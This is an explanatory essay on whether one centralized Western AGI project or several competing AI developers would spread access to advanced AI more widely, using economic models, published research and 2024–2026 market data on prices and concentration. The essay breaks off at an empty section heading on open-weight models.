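# Whether several competing AI developers or a single leading project would spread access to advanced AI more widely

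## What is being compared, and what counts as access?

The companies that build advanced AI mostly sell it as a service. Customers subscribe or send requests through an API (the interface to a model that runs on the developer's or a cloud provider's computers), and the developer keeps the model itself. Several of these companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful mental work that people can do. Some writers and officials in the United States want one national effort to build it instead. Most of the argument about that idea concerns safety and competition with China, but a national project would also affect how many people outside it could use AGI and how much they could do with it.

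Suppose a new frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability available, can do a week of a good chemist's desk work in an afternoon. If a single organisation owns the only such model, its managers can sell it to anyone, lend it to ministries and vetted laboratories, or keep it for their own research, and a person they turn away cannot get anything as good elsewhere. Now suppose instead that three companies finish models of about that strength at about the same time, and each has an enormous computing bill to pay. A person turned away by one company can try the other two, and the company that refused loses a customer to a rival.

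### The two arrangements and the forms between them

A single project is one public, private or mixed organisation that alone builds the strongest AI in a country or alliance. "Several developers" means two or more independent organisations that build AI of similar strength and can sell it.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers the extreme case, in which the US government brings AGI development into one project under its direct control. The government might not have to nationalise any companies. She points to the Defense Production Act, which gives the president power to make companies accept national defence contracts and to control the distribution of materials and services needed for that work. If the government used these powers to monopolise the computing needed for frontier training, it would in effect ban such training everywhere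 else. She adds that whether this is feasible is disputed, especially without approval from Congress or the courts, and takes no position on whether centralising would be wise.

Real arrangements could easily land somewhere in the middle:

- One dominant firm. Rivals exist and sell, but the leader's best model is clearly ahead, so customers who want the newest capabilities face one seller.
- A few firms under one government gatekeeper. Several companies train frontier models, and a single office decides which models may go on sale and to whom.
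- One trainer with many resellers. A single organisation trains the model, and private companies adapt it and compete to sell it.

Counting the organisations that train models would misclassify some of these cases. A gatekeeper may control access to models from five trainers, so that a single refusal blocks a customer from all of them. With resellers, there is only one trainer, but a customer can choose among sellers for as long as the trainer keeps supplying them. The number that matters to someone seeking access is how many parties could independently supply the technology. There may be many for last year's capabilities and only one for this year's.

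### Four measures of access

"Access" bundles together things that can move in opposite directions. Four of them are worth keeping apart:

1. Reach: who may use a model at all. It might be anyone with a payment card, residents of certain countries, or a list of approved companies (a restricted release). A model that its developer uses but has not released to anyone outside is an internal model, and its reach stops at the staff.
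2. Access lag: the time between a capability first existing and a given group being able to use it.
3. Affordability: how much use people can pay for. Every request takes computing time, so a model that is open to everybody can still be too expensive to run all day.
4. Terms: which uses the provider permits, whether customers may fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), and how easily the provider can cut them off.

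Access lag needs the most care because it differs from group to group. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compared the best of these with the best closed models, using an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, and found an average gap of four months since January 2026. People who run AI on a home computer wait longer. A 2025 analysis in Epoch AI's collection *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year or less.

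Both figures compare models that have scores, so they exclude any time a capability spends inside a company before outsiders can test it. For example, Edwards and Emberson's data list OpenAI's reasoning model o3 with a publication date of 20 December 2024 and an API version dated 16 April 2025. Customers waited almost four months after the announcement, about as long as the average gap between closed and open models, and nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how long the capability had existed before December.

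In June 2026, different measures of access gave different results. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the Intelligence Index, a composite of tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis (2026), with 60 points, but the firm listed it as "currently unavailable", so it had very limited reach. The strongest model a customer could use was Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.8, at 56, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 55. An ordinary subscriber was therefore only four points below the strongest model. The best open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3, scored 44. People running them were sixteen points below the top but had the most secure terms, since no company can withdraw a file that is already on somebody else's machine.

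Two months later reach had recovered, and users' access differed mainly in affordability and terms. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an August 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, put Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5 at 61 points, Fable 5 at 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 59, with much larger differences in cost than in capability. Opus 5 cost less per task than Fable 5 but more than most other models. Permitted use differed too. Fable 5 passed questions about biology, chemistry and the life sciences to a weaker model, so a biologist could pay the same price for it as a programmer and get less access. Opus 5 answered those questions itself.

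### Where the proposals to centralise come from

The idea of a single project came from military strategy, not from a wish to spread access to AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a school of thought that wants a US-led effort, modelled on the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, to reach artificial superintelligence first. The paper defines superintelligence as AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks, a higher bar than AGI. Its clearest example of this school is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in June 2024 that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage to whoever had it. Katzke and Futerman think such a race would defeat its own purpose, partly because rivals would have reason to attack the project before it finished. They also report an opposing camp that favours international cooperation,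 some of whose members would support a single international project or a global moratorium. As of December 2024, they judged that the Manhattan Project view was gaining influence in US politics but had not yet had much effect on military or industrial policy.

The most official version had appeared a month earlier, in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Its first key recommendation was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The Commission advises Congress on the security implications of trade with China, and all twelve members voted for the report. The report defines AGI more strictly than usual, as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. It recommended that Congress give the executive branch authority and funding for broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and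 data-centre companies. It also recommended that the defence secretary give AI-related items a "DX" rating, which moves government orders to the front of suppliers' queues.

The Commission's plan refers to companies in the plural, so despite its name it is not clearly a single project. In Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), commissioner Michael Kuiken explained that the plan had to work through contracts with AI companies, as he said the Manhattan and Apollo programmes had, and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. Such contracts could fund one developer or several competitors. Neither of the Commission's two steps covers who would use the AGI once it existed. When asked about its dangers, Kuiken hinted at government use, saying "I would rather have the United States government with this capability". But he was comparing the US government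 with China's, not with the public.

Work that takes centralisation as given has the same gap. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features, including pause protocols, a board with binding authority and a division for geopolitics. None is a rule about who outside the project may use its models. That's understandable in a paper about catastrophic risk, but it means that the effect on access has to come from something other than these features.

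### The Forethought note

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, discusses the general question, including access. The research organisation Forethought published it on 3 December 2024 and updated it in March 2025. Hadshar and Davidson call it "a rough research note", shared for feedback, and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. The note is a careful list of considerations, with no data or model, and its conclusions deserve about as much confidence as Hadshar and Davidson place in them.

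Footnotes to the version of *Should there be just one western AGI project?* on the forum LessWrong set out its scope. Centralising means either merging all existing AGI projects or shutting down all but the leader. Either would require substantial US government involvement, possibly nationalisation, though Hadshar and Davidson think milder forms are more likely. "Western" mostly means American. They count Google DeepMind as effectively a US company because most of its data centres are there, and they assume AGI will arrive too soon for anyone outside the US and China to plausibly build it. Chinese developers therefore continue their work whether or not western projects are centralised. This matters for access because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and an American merger would not by itself cut off anyone's access to them.

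Hadshar and Davidson compare a single project with several competing ones on racing, concentration of power, and security against model theft. They discuss access as part of concentration of power, and expect a single project to offer less access because it would lack a competitor's reasons to sell. They conclude that a single project would probably reduce racing among Western companies and concentrate power more, and that it could make the race with China and the risk of theft either better or worse. They find it "very unclear" whether centralising would be good or bad overall. Their tentative best guess is that it would be bad on balance because of the concentration of power.

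They say their view could change if a government could secure one project against spies but not several, or if somebody designed a single project that would reliably sell its best services, though they had seen no convincing design. They also put the risk of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10%, lower than many people in the field do. A reader who put the risk much higher and thought one project would be more careful could accept everything they write about access and still want to centralise. They also think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement is much larger than the difference between the arrangements, which is a reason not to expect too much from the comparison.

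One reader on LessWrong objected that the note had missed the most important consideration, namely that centralising would massively slow the development of AI. If so, access lag alone would be misleading. People might be only weeks behind the strongest model in existence and still have worse AI than they would have had under rivalry, because the strongest model was itself worse. (The reader may well have counted the delay as a benefit. Hadshar, Davidson or both replied that they did not favour slowing things down through untargeted bureaucracy.)

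This comparison matters only if centralisation isn't inevitable, and Forethought argues in an appendix that it isn't. Growing training costs push towards fewer developers, it says, but not necessarily to one, because two projects can split the revenue from AGI and both cover their costs if that revenue is more than double the cost of training. This calculation is a little generous because it holds total revenue fixed. Two sellers competing on price would usually earn less between them than a monopolist would, so supporting a second project takes a larger margin than a factor of two. Even so, rising costs need not leave only one project. Forethought adds that a government can be deeply involved through defence contracts and partnerships without merging projects, which is close to what Kuiken described two months later.

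Forethought has not settled on a single position. Will MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, January 2026) compares a multi-country AGI project with regulated private enterprise and a UN-led project. MacAskill tentatively prefers the multi-country project among the feasible options, but lists concentration and abuse of power among its drawbacks relative to private enterprise.

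### The market in December 2026

For now the world has several developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell the strongest public models and replace them every few weeks or months. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second on its index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Days later Google released Gemini 4 Neon, slightly stronger than its predecessor and about 17% cheaper per task. Open-weight developers, led by Chinese companies such as Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, are behind these three by a margin that depends on the work. In October Epoch AI put the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier, a wider gap than the four-month average across all abilities in May. The leading developers also have internal models stronger than the ones they sell, and outsiders have no regular way of measuring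 how much stronger. Acharya and Delaney's *The Hidden AI Frontier* describes an early case from 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 while holding back for months another model that had reached gold-medal level at the world's most prestigious mathematics competition.

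## Why would rivalry spread access further than a single project?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can each hold models back for a while, but they risk losing customers to the other two. Hadshar and Davidson's case for several developers in the Forethought note rests on this pressure. They write that competition "incentivizes selling better products sooner to more people for less money". This covers lag, reach and affordability, three of the four measures of access. It doesn't cover the fourth, terms, but customers who can leave have some bargaining power over those too.

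Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. Developers who compete for customers gain by selling better models, sooner, to more people and at lower prices.
2. A single project would have no Western competitor.
3. Nothing else would push it to sell as hard.
4. So people outside the project would get less access to advanced AI than several developers would give them.

The claim that competition between AI developers would spread access is ordinary economics, and nobody disputes that competition usually has this effect for most goods. It holds for AI only while selling a model is more profitable than keeping it in-house. A single project would by definition have no Western competitor, though it would still have Chinese ones.

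The claim that only competition would push a single project to sell is a guess about an organisation that doesn't exist yet. It is probably right about a secret military programme, but probably wrong about a public body legally required to serve everyone. Hadshar and Davidson say only that a single project "wouldn't naturally" have a competitor's incentive, and they accept that a government could try to create that incentive, for example by having many companies resell the project's models. They worry that this arrangement would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to reverse.

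The argument also has a gap, because "a single project" covers organisations that would behave very differently. A private monopolist has a strong reason to sell access, to make money, but no reason to sell it cheaply. A small worked example shows how much the kind of organisation matters.

### One developer and three developers

In this invented example, customers buy Q units of AI use at a price of P = 100 − Q, so they buy 40 units at a price of 60 and 60 units at a price of 40. Each unit costs 20 in computing time to serve (the marginal cost), and a developer has to spend 300 on training before it can sell anything (the fixed cost).

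A profit-seeking monopolist that charges everyone the same price earns P − 20 on each of Q units, or (80 − Q) × Q in total. This is largest when Q is 40, which makes the price 60. The monopolist collects 1,600 above its running costs and keeps 1,300 after paying for training. Its customers gain too, because most of them would have paid more than 60. Economists call this gain consumer surplus, and here it is 40²/2, or 800.

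Now suppose three developers sell identical models, and each decides how much to sell while taking the others' quantities as given. This is Cournot competition, which suits industries where companies must build computing capacity before they can serve customers. If two developers sell 40 units between them, the third earns (40 − q) × q above its running costs on q units, which is largest when q is 20. So each sells 20, the total is 60, and the price falls to 40. Each developer earns 400 above its running costs and keeps 100 after paying for training. A fourth developer would not enter, because all four would then sell 16 units each at a price of 36 and earn 256 each above running costs, less than the 300 that training costs.

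| Arrangement | Units sold | Price | Users' surplus | Developers' profit | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolist seeking profit | 40 | 60 | 800 | 1,300 | 2,100 |
| Two rivals | 53 | 47 | 1,422 | 822 | 2,244 |
| Three rivals | 60 | 40 | 1,800 | 300 | 2,100 |
| Single project that breaks even | 76 | 24 | 2,892 | 0 | 2,892 |

Going from one developer to three raises the users' share of the surplus from 800 to 1,800 but leaves the total unchanged. The 20 extra units are worth 600 more than they cost to serve, which happens to equal the cost of the two extra training runs. Total surplus is highest with two developers, because the third's training run costs more than the total benefits it adds, but someone who wanted the widest access would still want the third.

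The bottom row counts against the argument from rivalry. A single project that charges just enough to cover its costs sells about 76 units at about 24 each, which is more units at a lower price than three rivals manage. Its customers would be no worse off than with three rivals even if bad management raised its running cost from 20 to 35 per unit, or its training bill from 300 to 1,200.

A single project need not behave this way, though. Its managers might sell nothing, or they might serve 20 approved customers at cost and have taxpayers pay for training. If those 20 were the customers with the most to gain, they would gain 1,400 in total, compared with 800 for the monopolist's 40 customers, and everybody else would get nothing.

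Whether rivalry spreads access further depends on what a single project is trying to do. Three rivals deliver 60 units even if their managers care only about profit. A single project can deliver 76 units or none, and users have to hope that it starts with the right aims and keeps them through changes of management and government. The economic case for rivalry is therefore mostly that access depends less on the good intentions of the people in charge.

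The example also treats the running cost as fixed, but much of it is what developers pay for chips and cloud computing, and competition among developers helps users much less if those suppliers can take the gains. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief, puts Nvidia's share of the market for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, at 90% in 2023. If a dominant chip seller raised the running cost from 20 to 40, three developers could no longer cover their training costs. Two could, and they would sell 40 units at a price of 60, the same as the monopolist did when the running cost was 20.

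### The case for a single producer

In the example, a single developer always supplies the market most cheaply. It spends 300 + 20Q, while two developers together spend 600 + 20Q to serve the same customers. Economists call an industry like this a natural monopoly. More formally, if C(Q) is the cost of producing Q units, then C(Q) is smaller than C(Q₁) + C(Q₂) for any split of Q between two firms.

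This is a fact about production costs, and it doesn't follow that users are best off with one seller. The industry in the example is a natural monopoly at every quantity, yet users still get more than twice as much from three rivals as from a profit-seeking monopolist. But production costs more when it is split among rivals, and the industry may not stay competitive if left alone.

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, explain why AI development might concentrate in a few firms. Training a large general model has a high fixed cost, adapting it to a particular use has a smaller one, and running it costs comparatively little. Because the same model can edit prose, check code and plan a holiday, the developer can spread the training cost over many industries as well as many customers. Spending on computing power for frontier training had also been roughly tripling every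 year. At that rate, a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer developers, and Korinek and Vipra suspect that this realisation prompted several takeovers in 2024. In one, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI as part of a $650 million licensing deal.

The market's size changes, however. In the example, doubling both the number of customers and the cost of training still leaves room for exactly three developers. If training costs rise from 300 to 450 and the market doesn't grow, the third developer leaves and the price rises from 40 to 47. At 750, the second leaves too and the price returns to 60. Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether investment needs or expected profits would grow faster, and that is still the right question. The abstract of the published version, Korinek and Vipra (2025), mentions natural monopolies as a possible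 future tendency but doesn't forecast them.

Their other concern is market tipping. Many digital platforms began with years of new entrants, fierce competition and heavy losses. Then most of the entrants gave up, and the survivors started to earn the monopoly profits that had attracted everyone. AI could follow the same path, because near-identical products encourage price wars. If the three developers in the example competed by undercutting each other's prices (Bertrand competition) rather than by choosing quantities, the price would fall to 20 and none of them would recover its 300. Korinek and Vipra thought the market of late 2024 came close to this. Very low prices greatly help access while they last, but on this account companies may be accepting losses for a chance to be the only one left in the market.

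Korinek and Vipra expect network effects to do much less to tip the market toward one company in AI than they did for platforms, because chatbot users mostly don't gain when others join, as social network users do. User inertia does carry over from platforms to AI. They also describe an "intelligence feedback loop" that platforms never had. A company whose internal models are better than its competitors' can use them to build the next model faster, which widens its lead with each round. If further progress doesn't get harder quickly enough to cancel this out, one developer ends up far ahead of the rest without any merger or government order.

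### Why scale might still leave room for several

Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that the cost of training should be judged relative to the size of the market, and that by this standard training is cheap. They put the cost of training GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion, OpenAI's cost of serving users at around $5 billion, and its expected revenue for 2025 at more than $13 billion. A second company could afford to enter a market of that size.

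This calculation favors Goldstein and Salib's argument too much because it leaves out some fixed costs. Before a developer has anything to sell, it pays for a great deal of research, failed experiments and salaries, as well as a $1 billion training run. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the frontier companies were losing money, and attribute the losses mainly to investment in research, development and growth. But if a company has to keep making those investments to stay at the frontier, they are also fixed costs and belong in the comparison.

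Goldstein and Salib's better argument is that matching the best model in the world is enormously expensive, but matching the best model of a year ago is not, because researchers keep finding cheaper ways to train. They cite an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of ability halves every eight months. GPT-4 cost OpenAI over $100 million. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a stronger model in late 2024 for just over $5 million, excluding the research behind it. Goldstein and Salib draw a comparison with nineteenth-century railways, where the first railway's monopoly would not have lasted long if the cost of laying track had halved every eight months. In the earlier example, a training bill of 300 falls to under 40 in two years, which plenty of developers can pay.

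Competition from developers who trail the leader but release their models for free protects access to last year's capabilities but does little for access to the newest ones. The leader can charge monopoly prices only for what the free models can't do. This limit would also apply to a single Western project as long as people in the West could legally run Chinese open-weight models, because customers would switch to those if the project charged too much for its older capabilities. The limit is much less certain to hold in an intelligence feedback loop, where AI speeds up AI research, because a lead of a few months matters more when the leader gets more done each month.

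Goldstein and Salib also doubt that the leaders' huge user bases give them a lasting advantage. Developers now improve their models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones. Well-designed problems are the scarce input, and a company doesn't need a hundred million users to write them. The products also aren't quite interchangeable. Some people prefer one model for code and another for mathematics and pay for both, which leaves more room for a second seller than in the example, where the models are identical.

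Forethought's rule of thumb, that a second project is viable once revenue is double the cost of training, is slightly optimistic in this example. The monopolist earns 1,600 above its running costs, so under the rule a second developer could enter at any training cost up to 800. But two rivals would earn only 711 each, so they would lose money if training cost more than that.

In the Forethought appendix, Hadshar and Davidson give three more reasons to expect several projects. Markets often support several firms even where one would be cheaper. Competition may produce enough innovation to offset the cost of duplicated training. American law also discourages monopolies. This is a strong reason to doubt that one company could buy up its competitors, but a weak reason to doubt centralisation as they define it, in which the government itself would merge or close the projects.

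The duplication is less wasteful if developers spend the money testing different ideas than if they all repeat the same training run. Goldstein and Salib argue that AI needs such experiments because even the leading experts disagree about what will work next. They would rather let many companies make large bets, most of which will fail, than have one body choose. Their argument seems right for research but is less persuasive for the later stages, where several companies pay separately to develop much the same product.

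### Cheap versions for poorer users

So far the monopolist has charged everyone 60, but a sensible one would charge some customers less. Some people would pay 50 for a unit that costs 20 to serve, and the company would profit from selling to them as long as it didn't have to cut the price for everybody else. Charging different customers different prices is called price discrimination, and it is the best reason to think that a monopolist would reach poor users.

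If the monopolist knew exactly what each customer would pay and charged them that, it would sell 80 units, more than either the three rivals or the break-even project. It would also keep the entire surplus of 2,900, leaving its customers no better off than if they had bought nothing. This arrangement would rank best by number of users, which is a good reason not to measure access by reach alone.

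Companies can't see what each customer would pay, so they offer a menu of versions and let customers choose. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, work out the most profitable menu for a monopolist that sells AI by the token, the small piece of text by which providers measure use.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lawyer values each unit of quality at 10, a student values it at 6, and serving a version of quality q costs q²/2. The efficient student version has quality 6, where one more unit of quality would cost as much as the student thinks it is worth. But the lawyer can also buy the student version, so the better it is, the less the company can charge her for the premium one.

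In the model of Bergemann and colleagues, the monopolist deals with this by designing the cheap version as if the student valued quality less than he does. It takes the student's value and subtracts the gap between the two customers' values, multiplied by the number of lawyers per student. With one lawyer per student, the student's value becomes 6 − 1 × (10 − 6) = 2, so he gets quality 2 instead of 6. Raising his version to 6 would earn the company another 8 from him but lose it 16 from the lawyer. The company therefore won't sell him a better version, even though he would gladly pay what it costs to serve. With two lawyers per student, his value would become 6 − 2 × 4 = −2, and the company would drop the student version.

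The same thing happens with a whole population of users. In one example, Bergemann and colleagues rank users from 0 to 1 by how much they have to gain from AI, with more of them near the bottom than the top. The monopolist's most profitable menu offers nothing to anyone below one third, which excludes five ninths of potential users. A user at one half pays twice the marginal cost per token and buys a quarter of the tokens she would buy at marginal cost. Only users at the very top get the efficient amount. If the company charged marginal cost, everyone with any use for AI would buy some. The proportions depend on assumptions that nobody has checked against real customers, but exclusion at the bottom and rationing in the middle are common in models of this kind.

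*How should AI be priced?* (2026), the Toulouse School of Economics' account of the same research, describes many price tiers among companies that compete hard, so tiers are not evidence of monopoly. Anthropic's plans at $20 and $200 a month offered the same family of models with different allowances, and OpenAI reserved its advanced reasoning for a $200 plan. Some of this tiering reflects cost, because a user who sends twenty times as many requests uses twenty times as much computing.

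Competition could give the student another seller. A second company could sell him the quality-6 version at a profit for anything over its cost of 18, without worrying about the effect on the first company's sales to lawyers. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin later extended their analysis in *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (2025) to a leading company that competes with a fringe of open-source models. According to TSE, the users with least to gain take the cheap open model, those with most to gain stay with the premium one, and the leader cuts its prices for the people in between to keep them. So even weak rivals help poorer users directly and middling users indirectly.

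Competing companies may also restrict access. TSE notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google charged software developers a flat price per token, which in the theory is what companies do when they want to maximise total value rather than profit. It interprets this as a sign that they were putting growth first. Companies that later need to show profits will have more reason to ration access, and rivalry would limit that rationing but not prevent it entirely.

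A monopolist's poorer customers would thus often get something that could be quite useful, but they would lack the strongest version, enough use to keep an AI agent working all day, and any alternative if the company made the cheap version worse. Korinek and Vipra suggest borrowing non-discrimination rules from public utilities, so that nobody is shut out and similar customers pay similar prices. That would help a business whose supplier favoured its competitor. But a strict rule against charging different prices would also forbid the discount that made it worth serving the student.

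### Better models, sooner

The worked example held model quality fixed, so it could show who gets more use at a lower price but not who gets better models or gets them earlier. Economists have long disagreed about whether monopoly helps or hurts innovation. Joseph Schumpeter thought large profits fund and reward research. Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a monopolist has less to gain from a new product than an outsider does, since it replaces one that already makes the monopolist money. The monopolist in the example earns 1,300, so it would gain only 200 from a new model that brings in 1,500, while an outsider would gain the full 1,500.

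*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) found that innovation rises with competition up to a point and then falls, forming an inverted U. In the paper's model, competition encourages innovation among firms that are neck and neck, because a small improvement puts one of them ahead, and discourages it among firms that are far behind, because catching up is no longer profitable. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, by Griffith and Van Reenen, surveys later research and gives the inverted U a central place.

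Goldstein and Salib think today's AI industry may be close to the level of competition that produces the most innovation, because it has about four leading companies that earn enough to keep investing and followers that soon take those earnings away. This is an informed guess, since they have no measurement of where that level is for AI. Still, the leaders are closely matched, and Aghion and colleagues would expect competition to encourage innovation in that situation. Merging the leaders would remove most of that competition.

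A government project is harder to place on the curve, because it would not have to make a profit or satisfy customers. Its urgency would come from the race with China. Forethought says that pooling everybody's computing power could speed the project up, while bureaucracy and fewer competing ideas would probably slow it down. Pooling is the project's main advantage. If it put all three developers' training budgets into a single run costing 900 and priced the model only to break even, it would sell about 66 units at about 34. That is more than the three rivals sell, at a lower price, and the model would be better, though perhaps not by much. Goldstein and Salib note that doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing, and tripling the budget is about half of one. Three teams with different ideas could easily find a larger improvement.

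## How widely has the competitive market spread access so far?

Several companies have competed to sell frontier models since 2023, long enough to test part of the argument that competition spreads access. Older capabilities have become extremely cheap, and models that anyone can download trail the best ones by months. Access to the newest models has improved much less. Competition's contribution is harder to determine because chips and algorithms were improving at the same time.

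The most detailed data on prices and use come from Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. They drew on two sources. OpenRouter is a marketplace through which software developers can reach hundreds of models with one account, and it publishes each model's price and traffic. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, supplied records of how much each business customer used each model between July 2023 and June 2025. (Three of the four economists held posts at Microsoft or Amazon, which both sell access to AI.)

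The OpenRouter and Azure data both leave out ordinary people using ChatGPT. OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately young technology firms, and nearly half of its recent traffic was programming. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimate that OpenRouter has just under 1% of the market for running models. Azure's customers include more established companies, but they could choose from far fewer models, mostly OpenAI's. The price data are therefore more trustworthy than the market shares, since OpenRouter lists the same prices that other customers pay.

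### Many new sellers, few of them at the frontier

The number of suppliers grew quickly. Demirer and colleagues counted 43 developers with models on OpenRouter in January 2025 and 85 in December. The number of hosting companies, which run models on computers they own or rent and charge customers to use them, rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 a year later. But 75 of the 85 developers published open-weight models, and only ten sold closed ones, the same number as in April. Nearly all the new entrants had joined the part of the market that offers older or cheaper capabilities, and a handful of firms still made the strongest models.

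None of those few firms had a secure lead. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter's traffic at some point in 2025. The ten most popular models on the platform that December handled about 60% of its traffic, and none of them had existed in February.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds the same decline in concentration over a longer period using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. In Du's data, the index for the market for running language models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, roughly equivalent to going from two equal firms to five. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%.

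A customer with a particular job has fewer real options than these totals suggest. Within single uses such as programming, health and marketing, Demirer and colleagues found concentration scores between 3,000 and 5,000, equivalent to two or three equal sellers. Translation came close to 8,000, yet it was also one of the cheapest uses, at about $0.17 per million tokens sent, so heavy concentration had not made it expensive. Perhaps the threat of entry kept the price down, since plenty of other models can translate.

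Customers also switch between competing models less than one would expect from a simple view of competition. In a given month, more than half of Azure's business customers used a single model, and most of those that used several sent over 90% of their requests to one. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor on OpenRouter dropped by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's and Google's leading models barely changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model that was never at the frontier, seems to have brought in new use. These comparisons cover only 20 days before and after each launch and have no control group, so they are only suggestive. But a launch like Gemini 2.0 Flash's does more to spread access than one like Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, because it brings AI into work that nobody was paying to have AI do before.

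### The falling price of a fixed capability

The most quoted estimate from this research is that the cheapest model about as capable as GPT-4, the best model in the world in 2023, cost roughly a thousandth as much per token two years later. The shorter version that Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026 repeats the estimate and compares it with price falls in earlier technologies. According to passages from the article quoted in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, a German newsletter post, deregulation cut the price of a long-distance phone call by about 90% over 15 years, and Moore's Law made computing about a hundred times cheaper per decade.

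Price per token can mislead because newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and customers pay for every token. If the price per token falls by 90% but the model uses five times as many tokens, the bill only halves. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the cost of running a whole benchmark, by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price available at the time. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given score fell about five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. The estimates for graduate-level science and competition mathematics are reasonably solid. The estimate for software engineering is based on only 21 prices and is so uncertain that the data are consistent with no fall at all.

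Other estimates differ mostly because they hold different things fixed. In early 2025, Epoch AI found across six benchmarks that the price per token of reaching a milestone had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the milestone. In September 2026, it estimated that the cost of reaching a given score was falling about 13-fold a year. But in one of its examples, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to four hundredths of a cent.

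| Estimate | What is held fixed | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | Ability similar to GPT-4's, price per token | About 32-fold |
| Epoch AI, early 2025 | A benchmark score, price per token | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark score, cost of the whole test | 5- to 10-fold |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | A benchmark score, cost of reaching it | About 13-fold |
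| Du, cheapest tier | A price bracket, whatever the quality | About 1.9-fold |

The first row converts a two-year fall into a yearly rate, and the last row converts a half-life. Du's estimate is much lower because it measures only the fall in prices within a price bracket, while the models in that bracket also keep improving. A buyer at the cheap end in 2026 pays less than in 2024 and also gets a much better model.

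A tenfold yearly fall in price is a reasonable working estimate for tasks that AI could already do a year ago. At that rate, a task that cost $100 would cost $10 after one year and $1 after two, and very few goods have become affordable so fast.

### The newest models

The best models available have not clearly become cheaper to use. Gundlach and colleagues also tracked the cost of running whichever model held the record on each test, and it rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. Each token got cheaper, but the record-holders used far more tokens or were larger models. Du found that prices halved every 1.1 years in the cheapest tier and every 1.55 years in the middle tier, while flagship prices followed no clear trend. Du's finding is weaker than it looks because it rests on 62 prices collected by hand, and because Du sorts models into tiers partly by price, so a flagship that became cheap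 would stop counting as a flagship.

Demirer and colleagues found that most closed models stay at their launch price, and that a new version usually costs about as much as the previous one. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet cost almost the same per token. A customer who always buys the latest version therefore gets a more capable model for about the same price per token, but pays a larger bill if the new version uses more tokens for reasoning.

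The cost of running the best models may not keep rising faster than prices fall. In November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Neon cost less per task than its weaker predecessor, and Gundlach and colleagues' data end a year before that. They worry that if the trend does continue, the best models, which many consumers can use today, could become affordable mainly to large organisations.

As models of a given ability got cheaper, businesses on OpenRouter bought better models instead of paying less per token. During 2025, the average price they paid stayed near $1 per million tokens sent and between $2 and $4 per million tokens received. The median ability of the models they used rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on the Artificial Analysis index (scaled here from 0 to 1). But in December, nine tenths of the traffic still went to models scoring about 0.6 or less, when the top model scored over 0.7.

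Demirer and colleagues take this to mean that frontier models aren't worth the extra money for many jobs. That is convincing for translation and trivia, where people chose weak models and seemed content with them, but less so as a general claim about access. The data record what paying customers chose, so someone who couldn't afford to run a frontier model on a hard problem might appear as a satisfied buyer of a cheaper one, or not appear at all.

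### The open-weight discount

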